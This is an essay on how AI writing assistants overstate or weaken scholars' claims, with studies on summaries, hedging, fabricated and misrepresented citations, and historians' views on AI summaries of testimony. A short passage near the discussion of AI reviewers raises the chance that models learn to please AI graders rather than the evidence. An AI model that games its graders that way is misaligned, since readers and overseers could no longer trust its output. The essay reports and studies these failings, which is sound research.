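In May 2026, Requarth wrote that nobody had tracked whether scientists who use AI in their own field change their thinking without noticing. A test for such shifts in historians could use sets of documents for which independent specialists agree that two explanations are defensible. Several weeks before the writing task, each participant would read the documents and state how probable they found each explanation. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to write unaided, with an ordinary assistant, with one slanted towards the familiar explanation, or with one slanted towards the unfamiliar one. Another group would read the slanted assistant's arguments as a memo. To test for anchoring, the researchers would ask half of each assisted group to write down their own interpretation before switching the assistant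 on.

Afterwards, everyone would state their probabilities again, then receive a new document that counts strongly against the suggested explanation. If the assisted historians changed their minds as readily as the others, the earlier shift would matter less. A second survey a month later would show whether the shift lasted. Blinded readers could also estimate each historian's confidence from the text, for comparison with the stated probabilities.

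The main obstacle is finding enough historians. A study with two groups would need about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the 2023 experiment, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Giving each historian several sets of documents, some with an assistant and some without, would reduce that number considerably. But anyone who saw both kinds of task might guess the study's purpose, so the researchers would have to space the tasks out and ask participants at the end whether they had guessed it.

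## Summaries and abstracts that claim more than the evidence supports

Scholars also use models to summarize papers instead of reading them. A historian researching what economists have found about the money emigrants send home might ask for summaries of twenty papers and open only two or three of the papers. If a summary states a finding too broadly, the historian repeats the mistake as background to the argument, where neither the historian nor a referee is likely to look for it.

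*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Those texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The newest models were those available in March 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

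### What counts as a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features in the conclusions of each text. The first was a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a word like "many" or a percentage, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, because "the drug reduces pain" implies that the result holds generally, while "the drug reduced pain" describes the people in the study. The third was a recommendation to act. They called conclusions with at least one of these features generalised, and the rest restricted. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know which texts came from models, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100.

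One abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, were "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by writing that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in that group. The summary leaves out the weekly dosing, the comparison with placebo and the time limit. It also adds a claim of safety that isn't in the original conclusion.

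Other cases are much milder. An abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the group and the comparison but changed "was" to "is", which also counts as a broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader version, so their figures show how often models went beyond the text, not necessarily how often they went beyond the evidence.

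The best-known result is that models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. It covers three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) summarising 100 medical abstracts, with three different prompts. Twenty of those abstracts had generalised conclusions. When asked simply for a summary, DeepSeek produced 46 summaries with generalised conclusions, 26 more than the originals. When asked to be accurate, Llama produced 93, or 73 more. Summaries by the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. However, a test with only 100 abstracts could have missed a real difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 20 more generalised conclusions than the originals.

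Medical abstracts also give summaries many opportunities to add a generalised conclusion where the original had none. This was rarely possible with the 100 abstracts from general science journals, because 88 of them already had generalised conclusions. The 26–73% range can't be applied to fields where authors write differently.

### Human summaries and requests for accuracy

Human writers exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for the models. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement. If 25% of the human summaries had generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would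 imply about 62% for the models, or two and a half times as many. Specialists writing for other doctors are also a demanding comparison, since a university press office, for example, might have exaggerated more.

When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's excess of generalised conclusions over the original medical abstracts rose from 26 to 67, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction may work like telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler possibility is that the models didn't treat a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy, since the prompt mentioned neither. Asking models to keep the past tense, the sample and the time limit might work better, but the researchers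 didn't test this.

### Do newer models do the same?

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models from 2026, but there are reasons to think the problem could persist. For example, *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that training models to trust scientific sources, in order to limit misinformation, may also lead them to overrate scientific claims.

In the closest test, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty instead of scope. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings, and separately to rewrite them as newspaper reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each version with the original, without being told which was which, and chose the more certain one. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was low, so whether a rewrite sounds more certain depends partly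 on the reader. However, GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did.

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model. Across both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two did both about equally often. Larger models varied more. In newspaper rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of about 50% of findings and lowered it for 20%, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 32% and lowered it for 24%. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, lowered certainty more often than it raised it (31% of findings against 15%).

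When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. That balance is little help to an author, because an understated claim in one paragraph doesn't correct an overstated claim in another.

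The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0 for important summaries, because this reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. They tested different models on a different task, so both findings may be right, but scholars shouldn't rely on the setting to prevent overstatement.

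### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If many authors accept rewrites that remove hedges, published papers should contain fewer hedges. The largest count comes from *SciZoom*, which covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten hedges it counted together appeared 1.88 times per 1,000 words in abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and 1.45 times afterwards, a fall of 22.8%. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so this is roughly one hedge fewer in every 13 abstracts. Assertive words such as "demonstrate", "prove" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

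The before-and-after comparison can't show that assistants caused the fall in hedging. The later group includes every paper submitted after 30 November 2022, whether or not its authors used a model, and a lot else changed in those years. Machine-learning researchers took up new topics, and the average full paper grew from 9,441 words to 13,940. The mix of conferences also changed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because hedges became rarer within each of the two conferences with papers from both periods.

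Hedging may also have been declining already. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* cites Yao and colleagues, who counted hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* and found a decline between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If machine-learning papers were following a similar trend, researchers would find fewer hedges in the later group wherever they drew the dividing line.

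*SciZoom* argues that a change in research norms should have made assertive words more common, so a decline in hedges alone fits the use of language models better. This is weak evidence, because authors under pressure to sound confident could delete "may" without adding assertive words, and many of the assertive words just report results, as when one method outperforms another on a benchmark. The list of hedges is also short and omits "often", which limits a claim. The phrase "existing methods often" became about ten times as common in the same abstracts, after adjusting for the number of papers in each period, so some of the caution may have moved to words the study didn't count.

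A better analysis would track hedges year by year and check whether the trend changed direction after 2022, much as Holzwarth and colleagues did with marker words in biomedical abstracts. Comparing authors' drafts with the assisted versions would be better still. It would show which hedges disappeared and whether the evidence warranted them, since some were probably unnecessary.

### Why an abstract is a poor basis for a summary

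Some of the overstatement comes from authors themselves rather than from AI summaries. *Will AI be overconfident*, published in May 2026, tested this on eight journals from one publisher. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read whole articles and rated how strongly each one stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. Paywalls often limit models to the abstract, where they would miss some of the authors' caution.

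The study didn't test any model on summarising findings from abstracts alone, so it identifies a risk but doesn't measure how often readers encounter the error. No human checked the ratings. The humanities and social science journals were the two exceptions, with claims about equally strong in all three sections. The humanities result is uncertain because only 193 articles had all three. Many humanities scholars write no separate discussion or conclusion and may put qualifications anywhere in the text.

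### References that don't support the sentence

Readers use references to check claims. A reference doesn't support a claim if the cited work doesn't exist or says something else. Models make both kinds of error.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count of nonexistent references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. The August rate was highest in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science, law and the humanities, at 1.91%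 of references, compared with 0.39% in arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science.

The number of fabricated references is much less certain than the increase in them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice that number for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Their estimate is an excess over a baseline, which can include real works that the databases missed, while the *Lancet* audit counts individually identified fabrications and will miss some that are hard to establish. The count also depends heavily on the standard of proof. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 suspect references in computing education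 by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. Still, all three sources report an increase. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

Publishers and repositories can punish authors for inventing references because anyone can check whether a paper exists. A real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch, and Zhao and colleagues think this is more common. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some given for correct answers. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, drafts by GPT and Gemini often described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing".

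In a literature review written by a model, each reference may support part of a sentence while the conclusion goes beyond all of them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". In one case, a generated report concluded that three techniques would together keep a very large model fast. The cited papers showed that each technique could improve efficiency in some settings, but didn't test them together.

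Singha Roy and colleagues used a model as a judge to compare the main conclusions of AI-written reports with the full text of the works they cited. On one set of research questions, the judge found smoothing rated material or worse in 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, since a human annotator who checked a sample of conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's positive verdicts.

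This happens partly because the systems hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna relied almost entirely on search snippets, which are even less likely than abstracts to include a paper's limitations. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

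Checking references in a separate request also seems to help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, the models described a cited paper as answering nearly all of a question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34. An author could check a generated paragraph the same way, by giving the model one sentence and the full text of its source and asking whether the source supports the sentence. The author would still have to read the relevant passages.

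### When the hedge is the claim

A reader who doubts the summary of the diabetes trial can look up the dose, the comparison group and how many weeks the trial lasted. An interpretation often has no such details to check, and the qualifier may be most of what the author is claiming. Without "suggests", the historian's sentence states as fact that the Irish farmer feared a higher rent, though neither the letter nor the rent book records what he felt.

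A summary could go further and generalize from one farmer to a whole class, saying that Irish tenants refused money from America because they feared higher rents. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, this sentence would still count as restricted, because it is in the past tense and recommends nothing. Historians use the past tense for both broad and narrow claims, so researchers would need a different test for historical writing.

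Nobody has yet measured how often models make this kind of change to historical arguments. Belem and colleagues' results suggest that tentative claims are the most likely to be affected. Four of the five models they tested raised the certainty of 50–75% of the scientific findings that were originally least certain. Some of that is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative.

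An assistant improves a sentence when it deletes a hedge the author wrote only out of habit. The author can tell which hedges to keep by asking what other reading each one leaves open. In the farmer's case, "suggests" leaves open the possibility that his motive was pride, and a reader who is told only that he feared a higher rent has no reason to consider it.

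## Newer models that weaken authors' claims

An assistant can also make a claim weaker than the evidence justifies. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent versions of GPT often narrow or retract authors' claims when asked to make a paper hold up under peer review. The models were partly correcting authors who had overstated their results, and partly writing for an imagined reviewer, adding doubts regardless of the evidence.

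### Counting doubts that the draft doesn't support

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers written before ChatGPT, so the originals show how authors hedged without its help. Each paragraph compares its paper with earlier work, lists the paper's contributions, analyses its results or discusses what they mean. The researchers gave each paragraph separately to twelve models, eight from OpenAI, with the request "Revise it so that it holds up under peer review."

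Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared every sentence of each revision with the original paragraph. It counted a sentence as an ungrounded qualification if the sentence says what the results do not show, raises a limitation or rival explanation that the original doesn't contain, or confines a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Limitations that the authors had stated themselves didn't count. The measure is a rate per 100 words:

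R = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) ÷ (words in the text).

Suppose an assistant returned the historian's passage about the Irish farmer with two new sentences at the end:

> The father's refusal suggests that he feared a higher rent if the landlord's agent learned of the money. In 1850 the agent raised the rent of two neighbours who received money from America. These increases alone do not establish the father's motive. The son may have needed the money.

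The passage has 50 words and two ungrounded qualifications, so R = 100 × 2 ÷ 50 = 4. The historian's draft scores 0. The third sentence is true but adds little, because "suggests" already leaves the motive open. The fourth raises a possibility the historian may want to look into, but nothing in the draft supports it. A reminder that the evidence covers only two neighbours wouldn't have counted as ungrounded, because that limit is stated in the draft.

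DeepSeek-V4-Flash also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded what each revision did with them. A claim counts as softened if the revision makes it more tentative or limits it to the conditions tested. It counts as retracted if the revision describes it as not shown, or as holding only in a narrower form.

To test the sentence labels, Liao and colleagues had a third model plant sentences of known types in the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of 308 planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of 133 other planted sentences. Real revisions may be harder to label, because many of the planted sentences used stock phrases such as "does not by itself establish". Retractions are harder to label too, and in a sample of 762 tracked claims, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 11 as retracted, while two other models marked 17 each.

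### Which models add them

The authors' own paragraphs contain 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The table gives the rates for revisions by Liao and colleagues' twelve models when asked only for polishing and when given the request about peer review.

| Model | Polish only | Hold up under peer review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
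| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The older GPT versions add almost no ungrounded qualifications, and the increase becomes clear with GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), adds about one to a paragraph of ordinary length. The Claude and DeepSeek models stay close to the originals. Grok 4.7 adds nearly as many as GPT-5.5, so the pattern isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

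GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, whereas GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never retracted one in a single revision. In a paper on communication between software agents, the authors wrote that their results imply that their method "is a general model". GPT-6 Astra instead wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability". The authors had mainly shown that two extended versions of the method beat earlier ones, so they may well have claimed too much.

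In a second experiment, the models wrote new paragraphs for 16 of the papers from a sheet listing the method, the results and the conditions the authors had stated, without the authors' interpretations. GPT-6 Astra again added ungrounded qualifications. The sheet was meant to contain no overclaims, so correcting other people's overclaims can't fully explain why the model adds these qualifications.

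### What the author asks for

When asked only to polish, all twelve models left the claims about as strong as they were in the originals. Telling GPT-6 Astra that the paper was going to a leading conference made little difference if the author still asked for polishing. With that information, it softened 11% of the claims, compared with 9% without it, and retracted none.

GPT-6 Astra weakened many more claims when the request concerned the claims themselves. When asked to address a peer reviewer's likely concerns, it softened 33% of the claims and retracted 9.5%, the highest rate for any single revision. When asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, it softened 31% and retracted 6.6%. Warning the model that the reviewers were harsh and looking for reasons to reject the paper had no more effect than the ordinary request about peer review. Asking it to maximise the chances of acceptance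 had a much smaller effect (20% softened and 0.8% retracted), perhaps because acceptance also depends on making the work sound important.

Small differences between these figures may be noise, because each model wrote only one revision per paragraph. Two later versions of the peer-review request, which also told the model not to add results, produced retraction rates of 6.0% and 6.2% instead of 7.9%. The requests for accuracy also mentioned the conference, so the prospect of peer review could have influenced those revisions too. But mentioning the conference made almost no difference when the model was asked to polish, which suggests that the accuracy requests had their effect mainly because they asked the model to check the claims.

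Liao and colleagues also ran three rounds of review and revision. In each round, a model acting as a peer reviewer listed the paragraph's main weaknesses, and the writing model revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one paper, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", and the writing model changed this to "we therefore do not claim" that it does.

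By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Those by the GPT models contained 3.8 to 5.2 ungrounded qualifications each, and those by Claude Opus 5.5 contained 2.2. Between 24% and 30% of the original claims had disappeared because the model had replaced them with a disclaimer or rewritten the paragraph as definitions. In the later rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 also mistakenly added citations to work published after the paper.

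The instructions in these chains probably made retraction more likely. The writing model had to answer every criticism but couldn't run an experiment or add a result, so it could often only reword, limit or drop the claim. A human author could run the missing test, point the reviewer to another section or argue that the reviewer is wrong.

### Correcting an overclaim or adding a doubt

A softened claim may be an improvement, but judging that requires comparing it with the evidence in the whole paper, most of which the model never saw. Liao and colleagues first tried to automate the comparison by having a model check each claim against the evidence sheet. Two PhD students reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with none of the 12 in which it had judged a claim overstated or contradicted, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the verdicts.

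Two other PhD students then read the full papers and judged 58 claims from the revisions GPT-6 Astra wrote to address a reviewer's concerns. They didn't know which model had written the revisions or what it had been asked to do. The 58 were all 46 claims that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had marked as retracted and 12 that it hadn't. Both students found that the revision had changed 48 of the 58.

Both students considered 20 of the changed claims overstated or contradicted by the paper, and they thought all 20 changes were warranted. They considered four claims supported as written and thought those changes were unnecessary. Another 15 claims were interpretations, meaning they explained a result in a way that the paper's evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Both students thought six of the changes to these claims were warranted and four were unnecessary.

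The perfect scores for overstated and supported claims partly result from the questions, because somebody who thinks a claim is too strong will usually welcome a weaker version. It is more informative that the model changed 20 claims that were too strong and only four that were sound. But nearly all the claims in the sample were chosen because the model was thought to have retracted them, so the check can't show how many overstated claims the model left unchanged.

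The students also identified far fewer retractions. They agreed on 18, none of which involved a supported claim. They either judged the other changes to be milder than retractions or disagreed about them. By their count, GPT-6 Astra retracted about 4% of the 482 claims under this request, rather than 9.5%.

One change both students approved concerned a method for identifying which words in a text a language model relies on. The paper said the method did better on some datasets because their texts were simpler. GPT-6 Astra replied, in effect, that the comparison doesn't separate the length of the texts from other differences between the datasets. The full paper doesn't separate them either, so the model had found a real gap.

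In another case, the missing evidence was elsewhere in the paper. The authors had said that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than another set does. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores support the authors' claim, but they weren't in the paragraph the model received. A model can reasonably point out that a paragraph gives too little evidence for its claim, but it needs the rest of the paper to conclude that the author shouldn't make the claim.

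The added qualifications did less well than the changes to claims. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant (not wrong, but telling a careful reader nothing new), 16 were warranted and three were wrong. An "ungrounded" doubt, meaning one with no basis in the draft, can therefore still be a good one. An author has to check it against the evidence, as with an objection from a colleague who has read only one page.

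### AI reviewers and human readers

AI reviewers reward these doubts, which gives authors an incentive to accept them. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score single paragraphs from 1 to 10 and assume that the reported numbers were correct. Paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra revised to address a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall, and 1.84 points higher for soundness, than those it polished. The reviewers more often called the revisions for concerns too cautious, but even the reviews that did so gave them higher scores on average.

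The two versions differed in more than their caution, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. The deletions also shortened the text by about a fifth, and scores fell most where the cuts were longest, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. The overall score still fell by 0.41 points in revisions where Grok removed less than 15% of the words.

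The reviewers had some reason for this, because they were asked whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph and couldn't see whether the paper discussed its limits elsewhere. *Style over Substance?* found that AI reviewers who saw whole papers gave lower scores when hedges were added. The kind of caution may matter too, since "appears to" makes an author sound unsure, while a sentence about what the comparison leaves out can look like rigour.

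If AI developers use similar graders in training, models could learn to add qualifications because the graders score them highly. Liao and colleagues couldn't test this, since they saw only the models' output. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that Liao and colleagues didn't test, "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's general impression, and it isn't about academic prose.

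Human readers found the more cautious versions harder to read. Four senior PhD students read 20 paragraphs each, either as polished by GPT-6 Astra or as revised by it to address a reviewer's concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the polished versions 5.75 for ease of reading and the revised versions 5.05. Their ratings for the effort of understanding rose from 2.55 to 3.60. The AI reviewers had given the revised versions higher marks for clarity. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether they understood the revised versions less well.

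The largest change relative to its scale was in how certain the authors seemed, which fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5. The readers weren't asked whether the claim was sound or overstated, so the ratings don't show whether this drop made the writing better or worse. With only four readers, the study is too small to estimate how scholars in general would react, but the ratings are a reason to run a bigger one.

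### The same model can push either way

These results are compatible with the evidence that models overstate findings in summaries, but they show that assistants don't always make authors sound overconfident. Whether an assistant strengthens or weakens a claim depends on the model and on what the author asks for.

GPT-5.2 can weaken or strengthen authors' claims, depending on the request. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini cautiously worded paragraphs and asked for something "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions removed hedges or added superlatives or unsupported numbers. GPT-5.2 removed 55 hedges in 15 revisions. In Liao and colleagues' study, the same model softened 26% of authors' claims when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. An author who asks for "compelling" prose is arguably asking for stronger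 claims. Jha and colleagues used only three paragraphs, all invented for the test, and scored the revisions by matching words, so other drafts might fare better.

This also makes the polishing results less reassuring. A count of added qualifications misses any hedges the model deleted, so a score near zero doesn't prove that polishing left the claims unchanged.

Whether GPT-5.4 weakens or strengthens claims also depends on the kind of text. It lowered certainty more often than it raised it in newspaper rewrites, but Belem and colleagues found that when it paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 16% and lowered that of only 3%.

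Corpus studies may miss newer models' habit of weakening claims. *SciZoom* found that hedging fell in machine-learning abstracts, but it covers papers only up to 2025, before GPT-6 Astra existed. Repeating the count on papers from late 2026 might not help, because "does not establish" contains none of the ten hedges on *SciZoom*'s list. Its list of assertive words does include "establish", so an increase in such disclaimers could be mistaken for an increase in confidence.

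### Keeping the useful objections

All the paragraphs in Liao and colleagues' study came from computer science, where a paper usually contains results that can settle whether a claim is too strong. The students had the most trouble with interpretations, which make up much of what a historian writes. The objection that a letter and a rent book "do not establish" a dead man's motive is nearly always true. A model can attach it to any reading of the farmer's refusal, good or bad, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A more helpful objection would point to specific evidence, such as a year in which the agent left such a neighbour's rent unchanged.

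Telling a model to stop hedging is a poor remedy because it can lead the model to add unsupported facts. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into formal reports. With no special instruction, the model added 59 needless defensive statements. For example, one draft set a target for faster processing, and the model added that delivering the technology wouldn't prove that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had suggested it would. The instruction "Avoid defensive writing" cut these statements to seven, but the number of unsupported facts rose from two to 51.

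To solve this, Chang split the work among three copies of the model. One lists possible objections, another selects those that a reader would probably raise, and a third writes the report without seeing the rejected ones. The resulting reports contained two defensive statements and no unsupported facts, and they kept 93% of the claims in the drafts, up from 80%. Hiding the rejected objections seems to matter. When Chang showed the writing model every objection with its estimated probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, an objection rated at 10% still appeared in the text.

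A one-sentence instruction did about as well. When told that it needn't consider doubts or claims absent from the draft, the model added one defensive statement and kept 96% of the claims. These differences are small, and they come from a small test that used business reports, not scholarship, and was scored by another model. The instruction would also tell the model to leave out good objections, such as the gap GPT-6 Astra found in the explanation about simpler texts, along with the needless ones, and the count doesn't measure that loss.

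An author can avoid that problem by asking the assistant to list objections without rewriting anything, then checking each one against the sources. The historian might reject the objection that two rent increases don't establish a motive, but reread the son's letters to see whether he was short of money. If he was, the historian should revise the argument before asking the assistant to polish the prose.

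## Historians and qualitative researchers on interpreting testimony

Scholars can also ask a model to read the sources for them. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, tested how well ChatGPT does this by asking it to summarise the experiences of Holocaust survivors from their testimonies. He published the results in *Rethinking History* in September 2025. According to ScienceBlog, he used five testimonies recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut.

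### A mother's cut finger

Luisa D., one of the survivors, was seven at the time. She testified that her mother cut a finger to give her dying child a little blood, "the faintest trace of moisture". ChatGPT's summary omitted this. In Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a copy of the publisher's press release, Burzlaff says the omission alone shows why human historians remain indispensable.

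An omission like this is a failure of interpretation rather than a factual error. Any summary of a long testimony leaves most of it out, and deciding what to keep means deciding what the testimony is evidence of. Students in Burzlaff's course praised ChatGPT for sorting the testimonies into clear themes such as "wartime trauma". The cut finger belongs under that heading, but nobody could infer the act from the heading. A historian who wants to know what parents did when they had nothing left to give needs that detail more than almost anything else in the testimony, though one tracing the family's route may not need it at all.

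Another survivor, Samuel W., recalled receiving 25 lashes in a camp without groaning once, and said a German officer praised him for this. The label "wartime trauma" covers the lashes, but a reader who saw only that label wouldn't know that Samuel W. remembered the praise, or wonder whether he was proud of it, bitter about it or both.

Burzlaff's article offers five principles for writing history in the age of AI, aimed especially at people who teach about trauma and genocide. He advises keeping the differences between individual accounts, including the moments that fit no category, and not tidying up events that he thinks "cannot be resolved". He also says historians should "sound nothing like" the machine rather than try to outperform it.

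This is a weak test of ChatGPT. One historian chose the testimonies and judged the results, using a model from 2025 or earlier. No human wrote summaries for comparison, and an archivist writing a short catalogue entry might have left out the cut finger too. Asking ChatGPT for details that don't fit the main themes might have recovered it. In a fairer test, several historians would mark the passages they thought a summary had to keep, before seeing any summaries. The researchers would then count how many of those passages were covered in human and AI-generated summaries of the same length.

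In a smaller exercise from May 2026, Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, gave Microsoft Copilot excerpts from two published studies of disabled academics and asked for the key themes. One academic had said, "I was kicked out of my doctoral program when I was diagnosed with schizophrenia." The matching line in the summary was that participants "reported experiences of identity disruption and emotional strain". Frankowska-Takhari found nothing factually wrong in the summary, but she calls the change "moral compression", meaning that the summary keeps the themes but loses the force of the testimony.

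Besides changing the tone, the summary turns the academic's account of what a university did into a description of how the academic felt. This removes the evidence for a complaint against the university. Copilot was summarising several excerpts at once, so the line may not refer to this one alone. But a researcher who read only the summary wouldn't know to ask about the expulsion.

### Searching a thousand letters

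Historians who welcome these tools can reply that Burzlaff compared ChatGPT with an attentive listener, but that most recorded testimony has no listener. The largest archives hold more hours of testimony than anyone could hear in a working life. With a model, one scholar could search entire collections, compare sources in several languages and follow a question across archives, which used to take a funded team.

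Suppose the historian with the Irish farmer's letter had a thousand letters from Irish families to emigrants. A model's summary would probably describe families who needed money and were grateful for it, and might well omit the one father who wanted none. The historian could instead ask the model to find every family that refused money, read those letters, and check whether the refusals came mostly from estates where the agent raised rents on families with money from abroad. If they didn't, that would be evidence against the rent-book explanation. Reading a single letter closely can't test the explanation in this way. The historian would also have to read a random sample of the remaining letters to estimate how many refusals the model had missed.

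*Steering a Middle Course on AI in the History Classroom*, from the newsletter Generative History, lists transcription, translation, summarising, editing and indexing as useful tasks for AI, but says that AI is no substitute for "deep knowledge and hard work". One example is a historian who has read a handwritten document thoroughly and now wants a searchable transcript.

The historian and software developer Jason Heppler argues in *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025) that generative AI can't do historians' work, but says it transcribes images of documents better than any other software he has used. He also reports that Claude extracted data reliably from census forms, although models became less reliable in long chats.

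Some of Heppler's objections are out of date. He wrote in December 2025 that these systems can't respond that the evidence doesn't support a strong conclusion, but GPT-6 Astra now gives that response too readily. His point about gaps in the archive holds up better. Historians often learn something by asking who is missing from a collection, and a search of the thousand letters won't find a father who refused his son's money by never writing back. A model may well mention that possibility when asked, but it can't supply the missing letter, and a long list of search results makes the gap easier to forget.

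In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) argues that scholars should use AI for the tasks it does well but shouldn't let it write whole papers. To show why, he asked Claude to compare child-care policies across the United States, a subject he knew little about. Claude collected 232 state statutes and regulations. Cohen had asked for a table, but within minutes Claude had also written a comprehensive report, which he thought could become a decent review essay.

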